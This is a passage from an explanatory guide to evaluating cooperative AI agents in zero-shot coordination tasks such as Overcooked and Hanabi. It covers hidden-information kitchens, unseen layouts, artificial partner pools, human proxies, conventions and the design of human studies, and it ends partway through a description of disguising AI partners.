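A task forces players to pay attention to each other when something varies by chance from game to game and only one of them can see it. The variation makes a fixed script fail, because the players can't know in advance what they will have to do. If both players could see what had changed, neither would need the other to find out about it.

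A good way to test whether a task requires coordination is to remove the agents' observations. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict what the others will choose. The team's reward depends on how many predictions are correct. Agents that could see their neighbours' previous actions averaged 9.97 with memory and 9.59 without it. Agents that could see nothing still averaged about 9, because they had settled on habits that made everyone predictable.

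When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with programs following fixed rules, every version dropped to between 4 and 5. They then trained new agents alongside two programs that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point, so the agents had to watch their partners. Agents with memory learned to predict the cycles, but the blind ones failed.

Some of the same researchers later trained standard agents in 37 widely used scenarios and tested whether memory raised their scores (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*). It did in only 16. They also tested whether one agent's private information helped to predict its teammate's actions. It did in one of the five original Overcooked kitchens, but in nine of eleven scenarios from OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' redesign. It also did in two-thirds of both the older and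 the redesigned StarCraft-style maps, so that redesign may have achieved less than its designers intended.

Memory made no significant difference in either version of Overcooked or in Hanabi. I would not conclude that these tasks don't need it, because the results only show what two common training methods learned, and a stronger Hanabi agent might well benefit from memory. The agents also trained and played with the same partners, so they could rely on fixed habits. Memory may matter much more with a stranger, whose habits an agent has to learn during the game.

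### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

OvercookedV2 adds chance and private information. In the experiments, the cooks start in random places and can see only two cells in each direction. The game picks one of two recipes at random, and picks again after each delivery. A sign shows the current recipe, but only a nearby cook can read it. Delivering the correct soup earns 20 points, and delivering the wrong one loses 20.

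The penalty is there to stop cooks from succeeding alone. A cook with access to the ingredients, pot, plates and serving counter could otherwise ignore the partner and deliver the two soups in turn, earning points about half the time. The penalty cancels out these gains, so the expected score is zero.

Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of layout, each in a simple and a more complex version:

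- In *Grounded Coordination*, a button displays the recipe, but pressing it costs points. Cooks who train together avoid the cost by inventing a private signal. With a stranger, the button is the reliable choice.
- *Test-Time Protocol Formation* has no such button, but the cooks can tell when a delivery was correct. They can use this to agree on a signal during play.
- *Demo Cook* has neither. A cook who knows the recipe can show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot, and the partner has to understand why.

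Agreeing on a code during play can raise the score considerably. Suppose one cook always leaves an onion on the counter for one recipe and broccoli for the other, and the partner doesn't know which means which. Over eight deliveries, a partner who sticks to one interpretation earns 160 points if right and loses 160 if wrong, for an average of 0. A partner who learns from the first delivery averages 0 on that one and 20 on each of the other seven, for a total of 140. This assumes the first cook keeps the same code. If both cooks change their interpretation after a mistake, they can keep misunderstanding each other.

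None of the four training methods that Gessler and colleagues tried could do this reliably. With their own training partners, ordinary self-play agents scored about 145 to 194 in every layout. The table shows the average cross-play scores. Fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues proposed, trains an agent with a group of self-play agents and earlier saved versions of them.

| Layout | Self-play | Added states | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
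|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

These results are better evidence of a coordination problem than those from the original kitchens. In the ring version of Grounded Coordination, practice in unfamiliar situations did not narrow the gap, which went from 175 to 183. Recordings of the games show self-play agents signalling with ingredients on the middle counter, while agents that had not trained together stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. In the simple Demo Cook layout, however, the same practice cut the gap from 138 to 54, so much of the difficulty there came from unfamiliarity.

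Gessler and colleagues did not test people in these layouts, so their results show only that the layouts are hard for these agents.

Even with hidden information, a task requires coordination only if there is more than one best way to use that information. Tiny Hanabi, a toy game with a small table of payoffs, originally had a single best joint strategy, worth 10 points. Agents trained separately could all arrive at it without having to choose between equally good strategies. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) changes the payoffs so that two conventions are equally good and there is a safe option for players who don't know which one their partner uses. It also describes a signalling game in which the buttons and the signals have different names, such as "apple" and "square", which presumably makes it harder for language models to match them by name alone.

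Hanabi hides information by rule, but a player can always see what the others do. In a kitchen with limited vision, the partner can walk out of sight. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to estimate where an unseen partner is and what it will do next. With 12 partners it had not trained with, the agent averaged 249 points in an open layout, compared with 165.5 for the best of six other methods. In another of the four layouts, the scores were 25.4 and 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error. An agent can therefore be good at tracking a partner but untested at interpreting hints, or the reverse.

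### Unfamiliar kitchens

All the tests described so far use kitchens that the agents have practised in. A household robot that can cook with strangers in only one kitchen would be of little use. Two groups have tested cooperation in kitchens that were new to the agents, and they got very different results.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues let agents train in any number of computer-generated kitchens, but never in the test kitchens. The test set consists of the five original kitchens and 32 others, many mirrored, rotated or squeezed versions of the same design. A mirrored kitchen needs the same strategy as the original, so an agent that understands the task should do equally well in both. For tests with unfamiliar partners, the researchers trained groups of 24 agents of low, medium and high skill.

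The best of the four methods tested for generating training kitchens was PAIRED, in which a second program learns to design kitchens suited to the cooks' current ability. When playing with copies of themselves in the five original kitchens, PAIRED agents averaged 13 points, while agents trained in those kitchens averaged 217. The PAIRED agents delivered at least two soups in only 14.6% of games, and with unfamiliar partners they often did only slightly better than a cook that acts at random.

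An average of 13 points is less than one soup per game. An agent that can hardly cook with a copy of itself will also fail with a stranger, and that failure shows almost nothing about its ability to coordinate. The benchmark is a demanding test of general competence, but it can separate good partners from bad ones only once agents can do the basic work. The training may also add to the difficulty, since roughly a quarter of the randomly generated kitchens were impossible to complete.

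Jha and colleagues generated only solvable kitchens. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains an agent by self-play on a task that keeps changing. They first tried it in a small game where two players earn points by standing on different green squares. Ordinary self-play agents learn a fixed rule about who goes where, which fails with other agents. CEC agents trained with random positions and never saw the standard version of the game. They still scored 0.931 on that version with unfamiliar partners, where a perfectly adaptable player would score 0.955.

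For Overcooked, the generator takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens, places the pots, plates, onions, serving counters and cooks at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. The researchers used 100 new kitchens from this generator to test both CEC and methods that train in a single kitchen. Agents trained by fictitious co-play scored zero in all of them, as did agents trained by E3T, which makes the training partner act partly at random. CEC agents did significantly better than every other kind.

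In a study with 80 people, CEC agents that had never trained in the Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring kitchens scored higher there than fictitious co-play agents that had. E3T agents, which had also trained there, scored highest. This is good evidence that training on varied tasks can partly make up for a lack of variety in partners.

It is less clear how new the test kitchens were to the CEC agents. The generator rejects a kitchen only if all the important objects are in the same places as in a test kitchen, so the agents had seen the walls before and may have seen nearly identical arrangements. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained CEC agents and tested them in 32 kitchens of their own, the agents averaged 0.46 points. The researchers describe this analysis as preliminary, and a retrained agent may be weaker than the original. Still, both results can be right, because "unseen" can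 mean anything from a pot in a different place to a completely new floor plan.

An evaluator can separate the effects of new kitchens and new partners by testing all four combinations. Suppose an agent scores 200 with its training partner in a familiar kitchen and 150 with a stranger there. In a new kitchen, it scores 40 with its training partner and 30 with a stranger. Most of the drop from 200 to 30 comes from the new kitchen, but if the evaluator had tested only strangers in new kitchens, the low score would have looked like a failure of cooperation.

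### Setting up the test

The held-out tasks should match the claim being tested. If an agent will always work in the same warehouse, testing it with shelves in new positions may be enough. A claim about cooperation in general needs new floor plans and preferably a different game. The evaluator should choose these tasks before seeing any results, keep them hidden from the developers, and check that a competent pair can complete them.

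Giving the two players different roles makes it harder for them to succeed by copying each other. In Speaker-Listener, a standard task, the speaker sees the goal but can't move, and the listener can move but learns about the goal only from the speaker's short messages. The candidate agent should play both roles, with a separate score reported for each, because an agent that understands messages well may be poor at sending them, and an average could hide this.

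With three players, a hint meant for one teammate may also influence the other, and teammates can more easily make up for a weak player. Evaluators should therefore repeat the idle-partner check for each seat. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) supports such tests in Hanabi, with 1,858 recorded human games for two players and 1,221 for three. The number of possible teams also grows quickly, since ten agents can form 45 pairs but 120 trios.

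Whether to let the players talk depends on the intended use. With free conversation, a cook in OvercookedV2 could tell the partner the recipe, and the test would no longer measure whether they can work out each other's signals, though it might still measure whether the cook thinks to mention the recipe in time. In Hanabi, as Bard and colleagues point out, players can communicate only through moves that also affect the game. *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of language models, allows messages but makes them part of the difficulty. In its grid game, each agent sees only its surroundings and can message only one teammate at a time, so it has to decide who needs to know what.

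Time can be a source of pressure or a signal. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) uses a two-player version of The Mind, a card game with cards numbered 1 to 100. The players must put down all their cards in ascending order, without taking turns, talking or seeing each other's hands. Apart from the cards already on the table, the only clue to a partner's hand is how long the partner waits. Suppose one player waits one second for each number on the card, so that a 30 is played after 30 seconds, and the other waits half a second. Each keeps a consistent pace, but they have not agreed on one, so the second player will put down a 50 after 25 seconds, before the first has played a 30.

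In such a game, a language model's response time is part of how it behaves as a partner. Even in tasks where timing conveys no information, an evaluator should run the model at the speed it will have in use. If the game pauses while the model chooses its next move, the test leaves out delays that a real partner would have to work around.

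## Testing with artificial partners

A claim that an agent works well with people eventually has to be tested with people, but human partners are expensive, get tired and never play quite the same way twice. Artificial partners can play thousands of games under identical conditions, so they are useful for rejecting weak agents early and comparing the rest. How well a good score with artificial partners predicts success with people depends on how those partners were made.

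The table lists five kinds, starting with those closest to the candidate agent. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run.

| Partner | Main cost | What a good score can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other seeds of the same method | A few more training runs | The method does not produce a different private code each time | Whether the agent can work with anything trained differently |
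| Other implementations of the method | Many more training runs | Small programming choices do not ruin coordination | Whether the agent can work with agents from other methods |
| Agents from other methods | Building a varied pool | The agent can handle strategies that its own method would not produce | Whether the pool resembles the intended partners |
| Scripted partners | Expert time to write the rules | The agent can handle particular behaviours | Behaviours that nobody thought to script |
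| Human proxies | Recorded human games, plus training | The agent can work with play like that in the recordings | Other groups of people, and people who adjust to the agent |

### Other seeds and other implementations

Testing an agent with partners trained by the same method from different random seeds takes little extra work, because the evaluator already has the code. But evaluators can easily overestimate how much evidence this test provides. Eight agents form 28 pairs, but the results are not independent, because each agent appears in seven pairs. If three agents are weak, 18 of the 28 pairs include at least one weak agent.

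*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses each seed in only one pair per implementation when calculating uncertainty, so eight seeds give four separate pairs. This keeps an evaluator from treating a handful of training runs as a large sample, though on average it doesn't lower the share of pairs with a weak agent.

Zero-shot coordination is supposed to work between agents whose designers each write their own code from the same description. A proper test would need several teams to write that code, which is too expensive in practice, so researchers usually train one implementation with several random seeds. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this shortcut is reliable for other-play, the method that shuffles interchangeable labels between partners during training. They used Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi.

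They made 22 implementations by changing details such as the type of neural network, its initial weights and how the learning rate changes during training. Training each one with eight seeds gave 176 agents. Training an agent took up to nine hours on a graphics processor, so all 176 may have taken up to 1,584 hours, or 66 days on a single processor.

Wolski and colleagues discarded 11 of the 22 implementations because their agents averaged less than 5 points in self-play. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.89 points (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) with other seeds of the same implementation and 4.85 points (4.75 to 4.94) with agents from different implementations. They conclude that testing with other seeds is a reasonable substitute for testing with other implementations, though the intervals still allow a true difference of roughly 0.3 points, or about 7% of the score.

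The experiment covers one game, one zero-shot method and one underlying learning algorithm. Discarding the weak implementations makes sense, since agents that can't play reveal little about coordination, but it limits the conclusion to competent implementations. One team also produced all the variants by changing known settings, while separate teams might interpret the method's description differently.

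The result is not evidence of how well the agents would play with people, because every partner in the experiment had trained with other-play on the same game, and people may play in ways that no version of other-play produces.

Cross-play scores can also depend heavily on implementation. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), Kang, Lee and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play in Forced Coordination, the Overcooked kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone. The agents averaged 200 points in self-play and 10 in cross-play. Gessler and colleagues had also trained ten self-play agents in that kitchen, and theirs averaged 199 in self-play but 138 in cross-play.

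This is compatible with the Yokai result, which compares pairs of agents from the same implementation and from different implementations of other-play. It doesn't show that every implementation of every method coordinates equally well. The two Overcooked studies may also have differed in their test conditions. Either way, comparing a new method's cross-play score with a figure from another paper may lead someone to credit the method with an improvement that comes from the code. Retraining the older method in the same set-up gives a safer comparison.

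### Agents trained by other methods

Kang and colleagues proposed State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), which penalises practice partners for entering certain situations so that they learn detours, and then trains the main agent with those partners. The table shows their results in Counter Circuit for SBC and four earlier methods. Each agent played only with agents trained by the same method from different random seeds.

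| Method | SP | XP | SP-XP gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 | 32 | 126 |
| Fictitious co-play | 103 | 107 | −4 |
| E3T | 121 | 38 | 83 |
| CEC | 82 | 52 | 30 |
| SBC | 246 | 168 | 78 |

A small gap does not by itself show that an agent is a good partner, because an agent that plays equally badly with everyone has no gap either. Fictitious co-play has practically no gap, but SBC scores 61 points more in cross-play.

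The cross-play scores may also rank methods differently from tests with people. Among the three methods in the middle of the table, fictitious co-play comes first, CEC second and E3T last. Jha and colleagues found the reverse order in Counter Circuit in their study with 80 people. Each research group trained its own agents, so the two rankings are not strictly comparable. But such a reversal could also arise because each method was tested with different partners in cross-play. Fictitious co-play agents played with other fictitious co-play agents, and E3T agents played with other E3T agents.

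A shared pool of partners solves that problem. The paper that proposed Hanabi as a benchmark recommends the following procedure:

1. Collect a pool of agents that the candidate agent has never met, either scripted or trained by self-play, with strategies as varied as possible.
2. Show the candidate ten games that one of these agents played with copies of itself.
3. Put the candidate in a random seat with that agent for a single game, then erase its memory.
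4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times for each agent in the pool, using at least 100 different sets of sample games.

In games with three or more players, copies of one pool agent fill all the other seats. Otherwise, two different pool agents might fail to coordinate with each other, and their failure would lower the candidate's score.

The evaluator reports the mean and standard deviation for each pool agent, next to that agent's score with copies of itself. A table of the pool agents' scores with one another shows how varied they are, which matters because a large pool can consist of near-duplicates. One of the two training methods tried for the benchmark produced almost the same strategy in every run, so the benchmark's pool includes only one agent trained that way.

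Playing more games with each partner does not make up for testing with too few partners. If scores have a standard deviation of about 8 points from game to game, 1,000 games with one partner give a standard error of about 0.25 points for the candidate's average with that partner. But if that average has a standard deviation of about 5 points from one partner to another, testing with ten partners gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for the candidate's average across partners of this kind, however many games it plays with each.

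Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *ZSC-Eval* that a shared pool of test partners can also unfairly favour a method that trained with similar partners. For example, a fictitious co-play agent trains with self-play agents, so a pool of self-play agents is partly familiar to it.

Kang and colleagues went further than most by also testing their agents with partners from other methods, human proxies and 40 people. SBC did best in all of these tests, which supports using artificial partners as a first screen, at least when one method is well ahead. However, the comparison may overstate SBC's advantage, because the researchers tuned its settings for each environment but used the official implementations of the earlier methods.

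### Scripted partners

A scripted partner lets the evaluator decide exactly what the candidate will face. Wang and colleagues say such partners take a lot of work to make and are hard to extend to new tasks, because someone has to write the rules for each game. Scripts can also break when they meet unexpected play. When Hanabi researchers paired trained agents with a scripted program called SmartBot, SmartBot kept crashing because the agents made moves its rules weren't written to handle. Simple repairs still led to scores of zero.

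A scripted partner normally follows one convention, while a person may know several and switch between them. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) compare coordinating with such a person to two strangers who each speak a few languages and have to find the best one they share. They tested agents with hard-coded partners and with flexible ones that had learned to follow various subsets of the hard-coded partners' conventions. Testing with the flexible partners shows whether an agent can lead as well as follow.

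The researchers measure coordination efficiency, the team's score divided by the best score possible with that partner. Suppose two players earn points by meeting at a landmark, and the landmarks are worth 10, 6 and 3 points. If the partner knows how to reach only the 6-point and 3-point landmarks, an agent that leads it to the 6-point landmark has an efficiency of 6/6 = 1. An agent that follows the partner to the 3-point landmark has an efficiency of 3/6 = 0.5. Sriraman and colleagues report that their method did particularly well when some conventions were worth more than others. When all conventions are worth the same, an agent that follows well loses little by never leading.

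Scripts are also useful for odd behaviour that rarely comes up in ordinary play. Knott and colleagues (2021), cited by Wang and colleagues, argue that average reward in training or validation does not reflect an agent's robustness. An evaluator can supplement the average with unit tests, a term from software engineering. Each test checks a single behaviour and has its own pass mark.

In Overcooked, one test could have the partner stand in a corridor for 20 steps and then move on. In another, the partner could pick up an onion when the finished soup needs a dish. In a third, it could leave plates on several counters, which got some agents stuck in the Cramped Room layout. The agent might pass if the team delivers a soup within 100 steps. Even an agent that passes all of 100 independent runs could fail about 3% of the time (at 95% confidence), so testing for rare but dangerous failures requires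 many more runs.

Evaluators should list the result of each unit test rather than average the results, because in an average, nine easy passes could outweigh one failure that would stop the work.

### Partners that need different responses

ZSC-Eval, a toolkit by Wang and colleagues, automatically generates partners with preferences chosen to make them behave differently from one another. It gives each partner extra points or penalties for particular events. A cook, for example, might gain points for putting onins in the pot and lose some for carrying plates. The partner still receives the ordinary reward for deliveries, so it has little reason to sabotage the team. A second agent, which receives only the ordinary reward, trains alongside this partner and learns an approximate best response to it.

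The toolkit then selects partners whose best responses differ. Two cooks may take different routes around the kitchen but need the same thing from a colleague, such as a plate at the right moment, so including both would count the same skill twice. The toolkit also adds earlier, weaker versions of the chosen partners. Even a best response earns only about half as much with these versions.

To score a candidate agent c, Wang and colleagues use best-response proximity, or BR-Prox:

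BR-Prox(c) = Aggr [ J(c, p) / J(BR(p), p) ], taken over the test partners p

Here BR(p) is the best response to partner p, and Aggr combines the ratios. The researchers use the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters and averages the rest.

Suppose two agents each play with four partners.

| Partner | Best possible score | Agent A | A's ratio | Agent B | B's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
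| Expert | 240 | 228 | 0.95 | 168 | 0.70 |
| Competent | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 140 | 0.70 |
| Specialised | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Slow | 40 | 8 | 0.20 | 36 | 0.90 |

Agent A has the higher average score, 109 to 106, because it scores so high with the expert. Agent B has the higher BR-Prox, 0.75 to 0.60, because it scores higher with the weaker partners. Which agent is better depends on who will use it, but the average score alone would not have shown the difference.

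The interquartile mean drops agent A's lowest ratio, so A's BR-Prox would still be 0.60 if it scored zero with the slow partner. An evaluator who cares about the worst-served partners should report the ratio for each partner. The best responses are also approximate. If one is poorly trained, the denominator is too small and the candidate agent looks better than it is.

To test the toolkit, Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods in two kitchens by how well they did with people, and compared this with the rankings from three kinds of artificial partner. Agreement is measured by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Ordinary self-play came last in every ranking, which raises all the correlations, so the table also gives the correlations without it.

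| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Without self-play | Counter Circuit | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

ZSC-Eval's partners matched people best overall, but did no better than the human proxy in Coordination Ring. The worst method ranked last with all three kinds of partner. In Counter Circuit, self-play partners ranked the other four methods in nearly the opposite order from people, so they would have been a poor basis for choosing among them.

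This is encouraging for ZSC-Eval, but it is based on very few methods. Two random rankings of four methods would match exactly one time in 24. Rankings also don't show how large the differences between methods were. One of the five methods, HSP, trains with partners that have hidden preferences. ZSC-Eval makes its test partners in a similar way, so it may favour HSP, just as a pool of self-play agents may favour fictitious co-play.

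Tests with the toolkit also showed that the methods fell further short of the best response with expert partners than with moderate ones. Average scores can hide this weakness, because an agent may score more points with an expert while wasting a larger share of what the expert could have contributed.

### A shared set of human proxies

Human proxies are the artificial partners most similar to the people an agent will work with. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2) gives everyone who wants to test a Hanabi agent the same proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. Language models that simulate users are another kind of proxy, used mainly to test assistants.

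Its developers first trained models by behavioural cloning on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. The clones were fragile. The two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves, and the three-player clones in 66% and 76%. The developers therefore trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original clone. In simplified form, training minimises

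L = (1 − λ) · L(RL) + λ · D(clone, proxy)

L(RL) is the usual reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the proxy plays better. D measures how far the proxy's action probabilities have moved from the clone's, and λ sets the weight given to D. After this step, the proxies scored zero in fewer than 1% of games.

The developers checked in three ways whether the stronger proxies still played like people. They first paired the proxies with the original clones. Apart from some complete failures, the pairs usually played very well together, which suggests that the proxies had kept the clones' conventions.

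They also had the proxies predict human moves in recorded games that the clones had not trained on. The two-player proxies' first choice matched the human move 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points below the clones' rate. The human move was among these proxies' top four choices 95% of the time.

Finally, they compared how often players gave hints and how much players knew about the cards they played. In the two-player recordings, players gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could, compared with 45% and 48% for the proxies. Players in the recordings knew 44% of the colours and numbers of the cards they played, compared with 43% to 44% for the proxies.

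Developers cannot download the proxies and must test their agents through an online interface. They register the evaluation in advance, receive a private key and get one run of 1,000 games. These rules prevent them from training on the test partners, or from running the test many times and reporting the best result. They can train with 3,079 games that the organisers released. The drawback is that outsiders can't examine the proxies to see which human habits they lack.

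The first leaderboard, from 2025, gives these mean scores (the medians are often quite different):

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning (OBL) | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone (BR-BC) | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone refined by self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
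| DeepSeek-R1, told the players' conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone (BC) | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 20.86 |

Off-belief learning trains agents in levels. The first level learns to take a partner's actions literally, and each later level may read more into them, based on how the level below plays. The level-4 agent in the table used no human data, but came within 1.72 points of the proxies' own score and beat every agent trained on the released games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games, so its narrow lead among the three-player entrants is uncertain.

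The clone had the lowest score in both columns, although it predicted human moves better than any other entrant tested on this. It had trained on fewer than 2,000 games for each number of players, and it often led the team to lose all three lives. Evaluators therefore can't measure how accurately an AI predicts people's moves instead of having it play with them.

These scores support a claim about a particular group of players, because all the recorded games follow the H-Group conventions, which one online community publishes and teaches. The developers reply that the conventions are a collection of techniques that players combine in different ways, so the data contain a variety of styles. That variety is within the community, though, and casual players elsewhere may never have heard of the conventions.

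The recordings may also contain too few bad games. None of the released games scored below 13, and the two-player ones averaged 23.37. In a separate sample of 425 two-player games from the same website, the average was 18.52, and about one game in five scored below 13. If the organisers selected their closed data in the same way, the proxies learned mostly from games that went well.

Both two-player proxies also come from the same training method and play well with each other, so 1,000 games with them are closer to 1,000 games with one person than to games with 1,000 different people. They can respond to earlier events in a game, but they don't learn from one game to the next as a person would.

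Most importantly, nobody had tested the proxies with people when the paper appeared. The proxies' developers say the ultimate validation would be to have people play with both the proxies and other people, and compare the results. Until then, a score of 21.04 shows that an agent works with these models, but is only indirect evidence that the agent would work with the players they imitate.

### Human conventions that proxies may lack

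An agent can resemble people on average and still lack some of their conventions. Fukushima and Puphal extended their comparison in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (October 2026) by looking at one kind of Hanabi play at a time. For every card played, they calculated the probability that it would cost the team a life if the player knew only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually cost a life.

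For example, when level-5 agents trained by off-belief learning play a card immediately after a colour hint about it, the literal risk averages 41.1%, but only 0.8% of these plays fail. The gap is 40.3 percentage points, presumably because both partners treat a colour hint as a signal to play the card. A partner who merely tends to hint at playable cards would also produce a positive gap, so the gap alone doesn't prove that a convention exists.

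The researchers compared the agents with 155 people in the sample of 425 games from hanab.live. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Plays | Level-1 agents | Level-5 agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plays | 1.6 | 21.7 | 26.2 |
| Just after a colour hint about the card | 1.0 | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| Just after a number hint about the card | 3.7 | 11.9 | 20.1 |
| Just after a colour hint about a different card | not reported | 13.7 | 61.3 |

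People and level-5 agents have almost the same results in the second row but very different results in the last. The human players use a taught convention called a finesse, in which a hint about one card means that the partner should play another card from an agreed position. When people played a card that no hint had pointed to, right after a colour hint about a different card, the literal risk was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed.

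Skill alone does not explain the difference. Level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points, well above the people's 18.52. Two human experts can play well together, and so can two strong agents, even when a hint that one pair uses routinely means nothing to the other.

AH2AC2's checks could easily miss this. Plays that follow a hint about a different card make up only about 4% of human plays in the sample, so a proxy could lack the convention and still match people on the average number of hints. Off-belief learning's high score also doesn't show whether the proxies have the convention. The level-4 agent averaged 21.04 with them, even though no level of those agents comes close to the human gap in these situations. Finesses may matter little to the score, or the proxies may seldom use them.

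An evaluator also cannot tell from the size of a gap how much a convention is worth. Fukushima and Puphal prevented level-5 agents from making certain kinds of play. When they blocked eight kinds one at a time, the drops in score added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. When one signal was unavailable, the agents could partly make up for it with others. The same experiment is impossible for finesses, because the agents hardly ever use them.

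Fukushima and Puphal then tested whether cloning preserves human conventions. They trained one clone on 1,700 of the human games that AH2AC2 released, and another on the same amount of level-5 play. The human clone reproduced people's response to a colour hint about the card itself. But after colour hints about a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. They suggest that clones lose conventions that are rare in the data. The level-5 clone kept most of the pattern in the play it was trained on, which they take as evidence that the small amount of data does not fully explain the human clone's loss.

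The finding is a good reason to check proxies for rare conventions, but the loss may be smaller than this experiment suggests. The human clone scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so the researchers paired it with a level-5 agent to measure its plays. Level-5 agents hardly use finesses, so even a clone that had learned the convention perfectly would sometimes see a finesse where its partner intended none, play the wrong card and appear not to know the convention. The level-5 clone didn't have this problem because its test partner shared its conventions.

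Fukushima and Puphal did not test AH2AC2's own proxies, which learned from far more games and then trained further by self-play. Those proxies rarely lose all their lives, so their developers could measure the convention gap by pairing two of them, which would give both partners the chance to use a finesse.

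## Running the study with people

People learn during a study, get bored, form opinions about their partners and sometimes leave early. Each can change the scores by as much as the difference between two partners, so the evaluator has to plan for them before the first game. Hu and colleagues planned more carefully than most when they had 56 testers each play Hanabi with piKL3, with a simpler agent and with a human expert. Even so, they had too few testers to establish that piKL3 was a better partner than the experts.

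### Whom to recruit

Participants should resemble the people the claim is about. The 73 participants in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* came from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. They were aged 19 to 72, with a median age of 28.5. This sample suits a claim about the general public better than a claim about experienced players.

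A small sample can miss the people an agent serves badly. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) tested Overcooked agents with 25 people from Prolific and identified which of eight trained strategies each person's play most resembled. Twenty people mostly followed the same strategy, three followed a second and two a third. If 5% of a population uses some other convention, a sample of 25 has a 28% chance of missing all of them.

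The evaluator should therefore divide the population into skill groups beforehand and decide how many people to recruit for each. Hu and colleagues let testers rate their own skill, and only two called themselves newcomers. Those two averaged 10 points with piKL3 (standard error 7.07). The only whole-number scores that fit are 0 and 20, so the average is far from both people's scores.

Self-ratings are also unreliable, because someone who always wins at home may feel like an expert until they join a club. A short test gives a better measure. For example, *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes a planned study in which 100 people will play a version of Lunar Lander, a simple video game about landing a spacecraft. One partner controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters.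 Everyone first plays 20 rounds alone, and the evaluator could use those scores to sort people by skill.

Sorting participants by skill would matter in this game. In a pilot with 20 people playing alone, participants tended either to land consistently or hardly ever to succeed. They averaged 77 points with a standard deviation of 211, so few scored near the average.

### The human reference arm

To claim that an agent is a human-level partner, the evaluator also needs the participants' scores with a human partner. These scores come from a human reference arm, which most studies don't have.

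Sarkar and colleagues compared their agent, CoMeDi, with human experts. In Coordination Ring, people averaged 3.68 with CoMeDi, 3.25 with an expert human partner, and between 2.08 and 2.48 with three other agents. The researchers conclude that CoMeDi surpasses human-level performance (p = 0.045).

The evidence that CoMeDi beat the other three agents is strong (p < 0.001 for each), but the evidence that it beat humans is much weaker. That result only just reaches the usual 5% significance threshold, covers one kitchen, and depends on who the experts were. If a single expert played all the games, for example, it would show only that CoMeDi was a better partner than that person.

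An evaluator therefore needs several reference partners as well as many participants. Suppose experts' long-run average scores with this population have a standard deviation of 3 points. If four experts split all the games between them, the estimate for experts in general has a standard error of at least 3/√4 = 1.5 points, however many participants the evaluator recruits.

Reference arms are rare partly because they are hard to organise. Each tester in the piKL3 study booked a 45- to 60-minute slot, and experts had to be waiting online when the tester arrived. Hu and colleagues write that they could not easily collect more games because finding enough people with good intentions and managing anonymous matches between humans were difficult.

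### Hiding which partner is the AI

People may treat a partner differently once they know it is an AI, as some did in the first Overcooked study and in the games with Cicero. If participants know which partner is human, the evaluator can't separate the effects of such reactions from those of the partners' ability.

Hu and colleagues ran their games on a modified copy of a public Hanabi website and disguised the partners in several ways:

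- Every player, human or AI, had a random username.
- The site had no chat, and players could not watch other games or replay finished ones.
- Players could not create games or invite anyone, so testers could not choose their partners.
- Both AI agents waited before each move, and waited longer when the decision was harder.

The minimum wait was proportional to the entropy of the agent's choice, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible moves:

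H = −Σ p ln p

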